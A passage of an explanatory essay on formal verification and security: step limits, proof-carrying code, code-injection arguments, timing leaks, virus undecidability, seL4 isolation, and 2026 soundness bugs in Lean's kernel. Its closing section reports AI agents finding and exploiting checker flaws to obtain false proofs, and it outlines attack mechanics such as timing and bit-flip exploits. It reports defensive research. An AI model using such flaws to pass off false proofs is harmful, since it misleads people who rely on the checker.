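otherwise: reply "no answer within 100,000 steps"
```

Now 100,000 − k shrinks on every pass, and the invariant 0 ≤ k ≤ 100,000 keeps it from going below zero. To prove that any number the server returns as an answer is correct, the builder adds to the invariant that x is the number the sequence reaches after k steps. The builder can also prove a limit on memory. Since 3x + 1 is never more than 4x, each step adds at most two binary digits, so x grows by at most 200,000 digits, or 25 kilobytes. These proofs work whether the conjecture is true or false.

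With the limit, the server only has to check whether the sequence reaches 1 within 100,000 steps, not whether it ever does. It can check this by computing at most that many steps.

The server now refuses any number that needs more than 100,000 steps. With a limit of 100, it would refuse 27. A limit of 100,000 looks generous for most numbers. Lech Mazur's theorem on ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, shows that at least a fixed share of the starting numbers below any large enough bound reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with 1,000 digits, this is about 24,000 steps. But the program does not meet the needs of a customer who requires the right answer for every number, and nobody can yet prove that the original program does.

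Alternatively, the builder could keep the unlimited loop and accept only numbers below 2<sup>71</sup>. The proof would then depend on the computation that Angeltveit cites, and the server would refuse all larger numbers, including easy ones such as 2<sup>100</sup>.

Whether a refusal is acceptable depends on the program. A website can show an error message, but an aircraft's control software has to do something at every moment, so its builder would need to specify a safe fallback and prove that it works.

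Necula recommends the same kind of change in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Inserting bounds checks before array operations makes it easy to prove that no access is out of bounds, though the program runs a little slower. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the biggest benefit of proofs may come from changes to the design. He reasons in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) that engineers who have to prove something about every corner case will push for simpler systems.

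### Languages in which every program halts

Some programming languages make step limits unnecessary by restricting loops and recursion so that every program halts. A programmer has to fix the number of passes before a loop starts, and a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its data. Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean need a language like this because they treat a proof as a kind of program, and a "proof" allowed to run forever could appear to prove anything.

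The halting problem is trivially decidable for a language in which every program halts, but other questions can still be undecidable. For any program P in an ordinary language and any input x, there is a program in the restricted language that takes a number k, simulates P on x for k steps, and outputs 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it outputs 0 for every k exactly when P never stops on x. So a procedure that could decide whether a given program in the restricted language always outputs 0 would also solve the halting problem for ordinary programs.

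The Goldbach program from the previous section also halts on every input, because it tries only a limited number of pairs, but nobody knows whether it ever crashes.

Necula and Lee wrote an even more restricted kind of program, packet filters, which are small programs that run inside an operating system and choose which network packets an application will receive. Their rules allowed a filter to jump forwards but never backwards, so it executed each instruction at most once and then stopped. A filter could still have read memory that didn't belong to it, so each one needed a proof of memory safety. Because the filters had no loops, these proofs needed no loop invariants and were short.

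The restriction also means that no language of this kind can express every program that always halts. In particular, it can't express its own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and an input, and works out the result. If it could, someone could write a program D in the language that takes the text of a program, uses the interpreter to run that program on its own text, and adds 1 to the result. D would halt, because every program in the language does. But when D ran on its own text, its output would have to be 1 greater than itself, which is impossible.

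This rarely matters for ordinary software. A server is supposed to run forever, but its builder can write the response to each request in the restricted language and put one endless loop around that code. The restriction doesn't guarantee that programs finish quickly, since it allows the previous section's countdown from 2<sup>100</sup>.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Each line of a formal proof contains a statement and names the rule and the earlier lines it follows from. A proof checker compares each line with the rule it names, which requires no guesswork or ingenuity, and stops after the last line. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code and took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check the proof for each of their four filters.

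Finding a proof takes ideas, particularly for the invariants. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 2 on every pass, and the builder has to prove that i is never 7. "i is not 7" is always true, but it doesn't work as an invariant by itself, because it allows i to be 5, and the next pass would then make i 7. The builder has to think of the stronger statement "i is even", which each pass preserves and which implies that i is not 7. Necula calls the search for strong enough invariants very difficult in general and the main difficulty in the work.

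The search for a proof can also go on indefinitely, since no formula limits the length of the shortest one. It therefore helps to write the proof along with the code. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it is safe, and that reason is often most of the invariant. Someone who receives the code years later has to reconstruct that reasoning.

The person or program that searches for the proof doesn't have to be reliable. Necula and Lee used a proof-finding program that they described as a toy. It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and when it got stuck they had to add facts such as "a number greater than 0 is also at least 0". Kleppmann (2025) likewise argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up when writing a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

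### Types, refinement and proof-carrying code

Many programmers already write small proofs when they use types. A type restricts the values a variable can have. For example, a language could have a type for whole numbers from 0 to 63 and accept only a value of this type as a slot number for the buffer. A type checker, which looks for violations before the program runs, would then reject the copy routine if it lacked its length check. The encyclopedia article *Rice's theorem* describes the annotations in Hoare's logic as an extension of this idea from types to full correctness. In both cases, the programmer writes down information that a checker could not always infer.

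Types take little extra effort to check, because the checker runs every time somebody compiles the program. But ordinary types can't express every property, such as Necula's example of the rule that part of an operating system must hold a lock before it uses shared data. Some languages have types that can express any mathematical statement, so their type checkers are not sharply distinct from proof checkers. Necula and Lee's proof checker was a type checker for a language of this kind.

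In stepwise refinement, the programmer starts with the specification, treats it as a very abstract program, and replaces it piece by piece with something more concrete. For example, "Copy the first n bytes or reject the packet" becomes a check and a loop, and the loop becomes machine instructions. At every stage, the programmer proves that the new version does only what the previous one allowed. Together, these proofs show that the final code meets the specification.

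If a computer can carry out the steps, it can produce many programs along with their proofs. Chlipala's project Fiat Cryptography does something like this for the arithmetic used in encryption, generating fast low-level code and a proof that the code is correct. By 2018, Google's Chrome browser was using this code to set up most of its secure web connections.

With types and refinement, the proof usually stays with the people who built the program. Necula's proof-carrying code sends the proof with the machine code, which makes it useful for programs from outsiders. The receiver first publishes a safety policy, and the sender attaches a proof that the code complies. The receiver computes the proof obligations from the code that arrived and checks that the proof covers them. The receiver has to trust the policy and the tools that apply it, but not the sender or the sender's compiler. If someone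 tampers with the code on the way, the obligations will usually change and the proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code also complies with the policy.

The four packet filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and the largest took up 1,024 bytes including its proof. They ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters under the usual system, which checked each memory access while the filter ran. For one filter, Necula and Lee calculated that the time saved exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on their university's network. The policy covered only safety, so a filter that picked out the wrong packets would still have passed.

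Necula doubted that people could scale this up by writing large programs first and proving them safe afterwards. Necula thought it more promising to have the compiler produce the proof. The compiler would start with a program whose types already guaranteed safety and preserve that guarantee through each step of the translation into machine code.

### Why a modest specification rules out code injection

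It may seem that a specification for a secure system has to list every kind of attack. Attackers keep inventing new kinds, so such a list would always be incomplete. Chlipala argues that no list is necessary for one of the worst kinds, code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Chlipala made the argument briefly in 2018 and at greater length in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026):

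1. Suppose somebody has proved that a system meets a specification, and the specification forbids at least one thing that a program could do. Call it BAD.
2. Suppose an attacker could nevertheless inject any code and run it.
3. Then the attacker could inject code that does BAD.
4. The system would then violate its specification, which the proof has ruled out. So no such attack exists.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might define the correct sum for every request, or require only that every output be positive. An attacker who could run any code on the service could make it return zero, which violates both versions. So a proof that the service meets either specification rules out code injection, even though code injection appears in neither.

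The argument also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. When defenders made it harder to insert new instructions into memory, attackers learned to build attacks from fragments of the program's own code. A specification about sums would have covered these attacks, unlike one that banned inserted instructions.

The argument is correct, but it needs a stronger condition than "forbids at least one thing". The first version of the copy routine had no length check, yet its author could prove that if n is at most 64 and the packet is complete, the routine copies exactly n bytes and stops. This specification forbids a great deal, and the routine meets it, but a packet with n = 65 still overflows the buffer. The specification doesn't cover that packet, so nothing an attacker does with it counts as a violation. To rule out code injection, a specification must forbid something for every input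 an attacker can send. The adder's specification does this, since no request may lead to an output of zero.

The theorem also has to be about the code that runs. A proof about a textbook algorithm, where memory has no neighbouring bytes, can't rule out an overflow in the compiled program. Chlipala therefore wants end-to-end proofs that cover the software and the hardware together.

Finally, the injected code must be able to affect whatever the specification restricts. Suppose the adder sends each result to a second computer, which replaces anything below 1 with 1 before passing it on. The whole system's outputs are then always positive, even if an attacker completely controls the first computer. Because the attacker can't produce BAD, the proof doesn't show whether the first computer is safe.

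Chlipala extends the argument to less powerful flaws, where it is weaker. One example is an online shopping agent with a bug that makes it repeat its last order over and over. According to Chlipala, this would violate even a specification whose only rule is that no order may exceed the credit card's spending limit, because the repeated order might be huge. But an agent that checks the limit before placing each order could meet this specification and still keep ordering the same cheap item until no credit is left. A bug that merely repeats orders can't skip the check, as injected code could. To rule out flaws like this one, the specification has to include what the owner wants, for example that the agent places only orders the user has approved.

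A loose specification can also permit serious harm without any code injection. The adder that only has to output positive numbers could answer a certain request with the administrator's password, written as a positive number. It could also never answer. The exact specification rules out both because it requires the correct sum in reply to every request.

### Leaks through timing

A program can meet a specification that determines every output and still leak a secret. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. Its answers are always correct, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker with a precise enough clock can find the letters one at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

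Chlipala's argument doesn't help here, because the attacker learns the password without making the program do anything forbidden. Chlipala acknowledges this limit and cites the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown as the best-known examples. The remedy is to include time in the mathematical description of the program, so a specification can refer to when each output appears as well as what it is.

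Programmers of encryption software usually follow a simpler rule called constant time. Secrets must not affect which instructions a program runs or which memory addresses it uses. The password program could follow this rule by always comparing all eight letters and answering only at the end.

A compiler can undo this repair. The slow and fast versions give the same answers, so a compiler guaranteed only to preserve a program's answers may replace one with the other. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, point out that the usual compiler correctness theorems are not enough for encryption software. They proved in Coq that constant-time source programs stay constant-time all the way through the compiler. Gilles Barthe and colleagues did similar work on CompCert, a C compiler that already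 had a correctness proof. They first had to change the compiler to remove possible leaks, then proved that the new version preserves constant time.

Programmers may also have to worry about the code around theirs. Kolosick and colleagues describe an encryption library whose functions run in constant time. If an application using the library has a memory flaw, an attacker may be able to read secrets that the functions leave in memory. The library's developers therefore erase these secrets, but a compiler may delete the erasing instructions because the program never reads that memory again.

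In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) explains that timing leaks can come from the program, the compiler, the processor or their interaction, and so proposes verifying the whole system, down to its circuits. Processor descriptions usually specify what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. In *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, Lau (2026) therefore uses descriptions that include timing, and hardware designers can prove that their processors meet them.

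## How to handle code that someone else wrote

A developer who cannot prove that a program is safe can change it, but people who run app stores, web browsers or cloud services receive finished code from strangers, some of whom may be attackers. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem do limit these defenders, because an attacker can send any program.

### Why no program detects every virus

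A computer virus is a program that can infect other programs, which means changing them so that they include a copy of it, possibly in altered form. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. Suppose D is a detector that takes the text of any program, always stops, and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can then write a program that contains D and works like this:

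```
if D(the text of this program) = "virus": stop
otherwise: infect another program
```

If D outputs "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so D has flagged a harmless program. If D outputs "not a virus", the program infects another one, so D has missed a virus.

Like G in the proof about halting, this program defeats only the detector it contains. Cohen points out that some detector exists for any particular virus. For example, his sample virus puts 1234567 in the first line of every file it infects, so a computer that refuses to run files with that first line is safe from it. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it by changing the mark to 123456. Cohen also showed that no program can decide, in general, whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, so defenders have no perfect method for recognising new versions of a known virus.

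Every detector therefore misses some viruses, rejects some harmless programs, or sometimes gives no answer. Cohen was willing to accept both misses and false alarms to catch many viruses, and ordinary antivirus software makes a similar compromise. But a defender who accepts enough false alarms can avoid all misses. The false alarm in the proof does no harm, since nobody needs a program whose only purpose is to make D give a wrong answer.

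A defender could also watch what programs do instead of reading their code, but would need to specify which behaviour is harmful. Cohen notes that a compiler compiling a new version of itself is a virus by the definition above, although it does what its users want.

### Rejecting code that nobody has shown to be safe

A defender who must catch every attack can use a sound checker and refuse to run any program it doesn't accept. Whoever supplies a program must then either write it in a form the checker can verify on its own or attach a proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

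Linux has a checker of this kind for eBPF extensions, small programs that developers load into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has complete control of the machine, so an error there can be disastrous. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025), a part of the kernel called the verifier examines every possible path through an extension and checks, among other things, that the extension uses memory safely and that it stops. The kernel rejects any extension that fails.

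A sound checker for undecidable questions like these has to reject some safe extensions. Hao Sun (2025) explains one reason in the Linux patch proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. The verifier tracks the range of values each variable can have, but not how the variables are related. Suppose x is a number from 0 to 15, and an extension sets y = 15 − x and reads slot x + y of a table whose slots are numbered 0 to 15. This is safe because x + y is always 15. But x and y each range from 0 to 15, so a checker that uses only ranges calculates that x + y could be as large as 30 and rejects the extension.

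The developer can add a line that stops the extension if x + y is greater than 15. The line never affects how the extension runs, but it gives the checker the range it needs (unless the compiler deletes it as redundant). Sun proposes a more general solution. When the ranges are too loose, a program outside the kernel would do the difficult reasoning and send back a proof, and the kernel would only have to check it. Necula and Lee divided the work in the same way for their packet filters in 1996.

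The verifier doesn't examine the kernel's own functions that extensions may call, and a flaw in one of those can undo the guarantee.

### Running code that nobody has checked

A defender often doesn't need to know what a program will do, as long as it can't do any damage. Isolation is the guarantee that a program, whatever it does, cannot read or change anything it wasn't given access to.

Suppose a website runs programs that visitors send. It gives each program 1,000 memory cells, numbered 0 to 999, and carries out the program's instructions one at a time. Before every read or write, it checks that the cell number is between 0 and 999, and ends the program if not. To prove that no visitor's program can change anything on the server outside its 1,000 cells, we only have to look at each kind of instruction. An instruction that writes to memory either passes the check and changes one of the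 1,000 cells, or changes nothing. The other instructions don't write to memory. So "nothing outside the 1,000 cells has changed" is an invariant, meaning it remains true however long the program runs.

This proof covers every program a visitor could send, even though no algorithm can decide in general what those programs compute or whether they stop. It doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because it is about one particular program, the website's, which takes the visitors' programs as inputs. The earlier proof that memory safety is undecidable itself depends on isolation, because Q had to simulate an arbitrary program without letting it touch any other memory.

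Checking every instruction in software is slow, so operating systems let the processor do most of the work. The kernel fills in tables that list which memory each program may use, and the processor blocks everything else. For any other service, such as sending a message, a program has to call the kernel. seL4 is a small kernel designed for this purpose, and Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two theorems about it. Both refer to a policy, which lists the components of the system and the rights each has over the others:

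- **Integrity:** when a program calls the kernel, the only changes that result are ones the policy allows that program to make.
- **Authority confinement:** after the call, no component has more rights than the policy allows.

The proof covers each kind of kernel call once. If two consecutive calls each make only permitted changes, their combined effect is also permitted, so the result extends to any number of calls. The theorems apply to the kernel's actual C code and establish limits on a component's behavior "without the need to consult the code of the component".

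The paper's example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks, A and B, which handle information of different secrecy levels. No information may pass between the networks. The router inside the device is a complete copy of Linux with millions of lines of code, far too much to verify. A small manager program connects the router to A. When the user switches to B, the manager destroys the router and starts a fresh one that has access only to B. An attacker on network A might take full control of the first router but still could not reach B. The manager has access to both networks, so the theorems don't limit it, and somebody has to verify its code separately.

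The policy also has to meet certain conditions. For instance, if one component can pass access rights to another, the policy has to treat the two as a single component.

A third theorem, confidentiality, states that the kernel prevents a program from learning information without authorisation, which integrity doesn't guarantee. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. To rule out unauthorised flows of information, the components have to take turns on a schedule set in advance. Otherwise one component could signal another by varying how much processor time it uses.

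### Must a system that can run any program be hackable?

A system that can run any program isn't necessarily hackable, although people sometimes claim, for example in online forums, that one of those programs will be a successful attack. The website that runs visitors' programs can run any program that fits into its memory, including every attack that fits, and none of them can change anything outside the 1,000 cells. A computer that can run any program can carry out any computation, but this doesn't imply that each program can reach every part of the computer.

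Isolation doesn't stop a hostile program from misusing whatever it has access to. For example, a mail program that is allowed to delete messages can delete all of them.

Isolation also makes it harder for people to use each other's work. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) lists three conditions that together let a virus spread everywhere: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can treat any information as a program. Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only policy then known to be provably safe, and that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. seL4's theorems allow a compromise, since a policy can permit some channels between components and forbid the rest. A virus can still travel through a permitted channel if the receiving component runs what it receives, but the virus then has only that component's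 rights.

### Whether an access right can leak

In most systems, access rights change all the time. A user lets a colleague read a file, and the colleague may be able to pass this right on. Before sharing the file, the user might want to know whether a stranger could ever gain access.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled access control in an operating system as a table. Each row stands for a user or a running program, each column stands for something they might access, and each cell lists the rights that the row's user or program has over the column's item. The system has a fixed list of commands for changing the table. A command first tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right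 to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't contain it before.

The authors proved that no procedure can decide, for every list of commands and every starting table, whether a particular right can leak. Their proof turns the table into a Turing machine:

1. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a program in the table. Each program owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
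2. A program's rights over itself record the symbol in its tape cell. If the machine's head is at that cell, they also record the machine's current state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. It tests for the old state and symbol, deletes them, and adds the new ones in the right places.
4. If the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another program.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Anyone who could always tell whether this right leaks could therefore solve the halting problem. If no command can create anything new, the table can't grow and the question becomes decidable. It is still PSPACE-complete, so answering it is probably very slow in the worst case.

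Harrison and colleagues anticipated that people might misread their theorem. They wrote that it "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who would only have to consider restricted or individual cases. They found one restricted case themselves, in which each command makes only a single change, but considered it too limited to be realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how hard that case is and corrected it.)

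A more useful case appeared the same year. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the size of the system. It became known as the take-grant model. Instead of a table, it uses a diagram in which an arrow from one program or file to another shows what rights the first has over the second. The rules for changing the diagram are always the same:

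- **Take:** if S has the "take" right over X, S can copy any right that X has.
- **Grant:** if S has the "grant" right over X, S can give X any right that S has.
- **Create:** S can create something new and receive rights over it.
- **Remove:** S can give up rights.

These rules only pass existing rights along existing arrows. A right can therefore spread only within the group of programs that can be reached from one that already has it by following "take" and "grant" arrows in either direction. Creating new programs doesn't extend its reach beyond the group, because each new program is connected only to its creator and so belongs to the same group. Under the more general rules, somebody could choose commands that made the table behave like a computer, but the take-grant rules are too simple for that.

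seL4's designers based its access rights on this model. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, describe their changes. They dropped the "take" rule, so a program can receive rights only from a program that is allowed to give them. They also made creation depend on having a right to some unused memory, which means that an isolated group of programs cannot use up memory that belongs to others. The authors proved, with a proof assistant, that the question of leaks is decidable in their model and that groups of programs can be isolated from each other.

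That proof is about a simplified description of the kernel. Sewell and colleagues twice tried to prove that the real kernel follows the take-grant rules, but had difficulty because one kernel call can involve several take-grant steps, and the conditions for the later steps may not hold partway through the call. They switched to comparing the kernel with a fixed policy, which led to the integrity and authority confinement theorems. An answer in the seL4 forum thread *Secure Access Controller Artifacts* describes the take-grant proofs as disconnected from the others and more of a conceptual exploration. So the take-grant model influenced the design, but the guarantee about the code comes from the later theorems.

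### Which rules a defender can enforce

The Linux verifier examines a program before it runs, while seL4 controls a program as it runs. A defender can also rewrite a program before running it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows which security policies each method can enforce on arbitrary programs.

Analyzing a program before it runs can enforce exactly the decidable policies, such as "the program stops within 100 steps". For an undecidable policy, such as "the program eventually stops", the analysis can only enforce a stricter one, such as the 100-step limit.

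Monitoring can also enforce some undecidable policies. For example, suppose that programs must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which contain the code that starts the computer. No analyser can decide for every program whether it will ever do this. A monitor can enforce the policy without predicting what a program will do, because it can stop the program just before it writes to one of these cells. The memory protection in ordinary processors is also a monitor in this sense.

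A monitor can't enforce a policy if it can never detect a violation while the program is running. For example, a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow, so a monitor can enforce a time limit but not a requirement that the program eventually stops.

In other cases a monitor would notice the violation too late. The paper's example is a service that lends an item to one program at a time and cannot take it back by force. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the item to the next one. To be safe, a monitor would have to know at that moment whether the first program will ever use the item again, which is undecidable. If the monitor waits until the first program does use it again, two programs may already be using the item. The defender can avoid this problem by designing the service so that it can take the item back. seL4 has an operation that lets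 a supervising program withdraw everything it has given to a group of programs.

Rewriting can enforce some policies that monitoring can't. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file didn't exist. A monitor would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file, which can take unlimited time. A rewriter can change the program so that any list it gets of the folder's contents omits the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file then behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it has.

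Rewriting also has limits. For example, no rewriter can make every program stop on at least one input without changing the behaviour of programs that already do.

Monitoring usually slows a program down, whereas analysis doesn't. A monitor may also stop a program partway through a job, and somebody may then have to undo the half-finished work.

### When data acts as a program

An attacker who can't run programs on a computer can often still send it data. An article in the magazine ;login: (2011) describes how carefully chosen inputs can turn part of a system into a "weird machine", an accidental computer that the attacker programs by sending more inputs.

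Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, makes this idea precise. Programmers have an intended machine in mind, with a set of states and ways of moving between them, and write code that imitates it on a real computer. A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a state that doesn't correspond to any state of the intended machine. The code keeps running, but each new input now changes the computer's memory in ways nobody planned. An exploit is a series of inputs that uses these changes to violate a security property.

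Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, and an attacker should not be able to do better than guessing. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server once and flip any one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells.

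One version of the server stores the pairs in linked lists, where each entry contains a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker flips a bit in one of these addresses so that it points one cell too far. The server now reads as a password a secret that the attacker stored earlier. When the attacker sends this "password", the server removes what it treats as an entry, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret. The server follows its own code throughout, so a defence that only stops attackers from running other code would not help.

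The other version stores the pairs one after another in a plain table and searches the whole table each time. Dullien proved that flipping a bit gives the attacker almost no advantage against this version. An attacker who can't flip a bit can achieve anything that one who can does, by sending at most 10,000 extra requests. Even if every extra request were a new guess, they would raise the chance of finding a particular password by only about 1 in 430,000.

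The proof covers a game in which the victim stores a secret but never collects it. When somebody collects a secret, the code for the table version sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in memory. An attacker could then flip one bit of that zero to produce a known password and use it to get the old secret. Erasing the secret as well would prevent this. The proof is still valid, but its specification leaves out something real users would do.

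### Choosing which inputs to accept

Defenders can make attacks through data harder by accepting only simple data formats. Researchers in language-theoretic security recommend choosing formats for which a simple program can decide whether an input is valid, and checking the whole input before any other code uses it.

A program can easily check that a request is a whole number with at most ten digits. A PostScript document, however, is itself a program that draws its own pages. No procedure can decide for every such document whether it will ever finish drawing the first page, because this is the halting problem. Someone who has to accept PostScript can run the documents in isolation with a time limit, but a format without loops avoids this problem.

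A format should also have only one reading. Otherwise a firewall might read a message as harmless while the server behind it reads the same message as a command. Designers often describe formats with context-free grammars, sets of rules for building larger pieces out of smaller ones. Harrison and colleagues mention that no procedure can decide for every such grammar whether it is ambiguous. The LR(k) test is still a sound checker, meaning that any grammar that passes is unambiguous, though one that fails may be unambiguous too. Most programming languages have grammars that pass, and the designer of a new format can write one that does.

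A valid input can still be dangerous, like the 65-byte packet that overflowed the buffer in the earlier copying example.

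## How to trust the proof checker and later versions

A proof checker is itself a program. If the owners of a server rely on a checked proof, they no longer have to trust the server's code, but they do have to trust the checker, which can't establish its own reliability. A defender can still check a proof about a packet parser without a proof that the checker's logic is sound. Only the second kind of proof is limited by two theorems of mathematical logic, which prevent a system from proving the soundness of its own logic and so seem to support the objection that proofs only move the problem.

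### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to systems of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. If such a system can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. For any statement S, a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S" only when it can also prove S itself. His proof assumes that the system can prove this conditional, and uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If this system proves L, then S."

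1. If the system proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation. S follows from L and this fact. So if the system proves L, it also proves S, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself.
2. Together with the assumption, this gives the system a proof of "if this system proves L, then S".
3. But that sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
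4. The system can now prove that it has proved L, and S follows.

Gödel's theorem is the case where S is "0 = 1". The statement "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "this system never proves 0 = 1", meaning that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this statement would also prove 0 = 1.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

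### What a packet parser's proof needs

The proof about the copying routine concludes that the routine never writes outside its 64-byte buffer. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to proving statements like "if this system proves that the routine is safe, then the routine is safe", which this proof doesn't try to do. The user infers from the proof that the routine is safe, and can have reasons from outside the system for trusting that inference.

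For safety claims, the user only has to believe that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms proved the routine safe but some packet made it overflow, the record of that run would give a proof from the same axioms that the routine is unsafe, so the axioms would be inconsistent.

A consistent proof system can still prove, falsely, that a program eventually stops. If standard set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "standard set theory contains a contradiction". The enlarged system proves that a program searching for the contradiction will stop, though it never will. Builders can avoid this problem by proving a definite limit, such as 64 passes through a loop, because a single run would expose a false limit.

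Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, uses a type theory that looks quite different from set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures mathematicians by citing a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated between set theory and a type theory of this kind, in both directions. The translation into set theory needs extra axioms about extremely large infinite sets. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, went further and proved that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in set theory with such axioms. Claims about what a program does can take this form, so someone who accepts set theory with those axioms has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic for claims about software.

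A contradiction in these axioms would be very surprising. Programming mistakes in a checker are much more common, and people found a series of them in Lean in the summer of 2026.

### The bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's proof checker is called its kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a checker accept a false proof. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro's paper on verifying a Lean checker, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the entire release history of Lean 3, the previous version.

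Then AI models became good at finding bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes the flaw that allowed it in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Some data types contain themselves inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these by generating an auxiliary type. A parameter that didn't appear in any of the data fields was left out of the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the user had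 supplied for it. An invalid expression there was enough to derive a contradiction, and from that any theorem. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "False" and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression hidden in the disproof.

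Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared independent checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it.

Events overtook this within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, and by 1 August de Moura could report that nanoda had caught all of them. The next batch was less one-sided. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the release notes of 21 August, lists these among others:

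- The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes fails to recognise that they are. It might confirm that A equals B and B equals C, but not that A equals C. The kernel stored its results in a way that merged all three into one group, so its answer about A and C depended on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent turned this into two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both.
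- The kernel skipped a necessary check when it couldn't work out whether an expression was a proposition. Nanoda made the same mistake and accepted the false proof.
- Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for programs written in Lean, counts the references to each object with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of "False". Nanoda doesn't use this runtime and was safe.

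So a second checker helps a good deal, but two programmers can make the same mistake.

Even a perfect kernel doesn't help if users can't see its result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue check marks that Lean displays next to proven theorems. The fault was in a low-level function for extracting pieces of text, not in the kernel.

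How much this matters depends on who supplies the proof. De Moura notes that the Collatz bug, like the first bugs Selsam found, can be triggered only by a program that sends specially made definitions straight to the kernel, which a person trying to write a correct proof has no reason to do. The guide *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. A defender who accepts code from strangers also has to assume malice.

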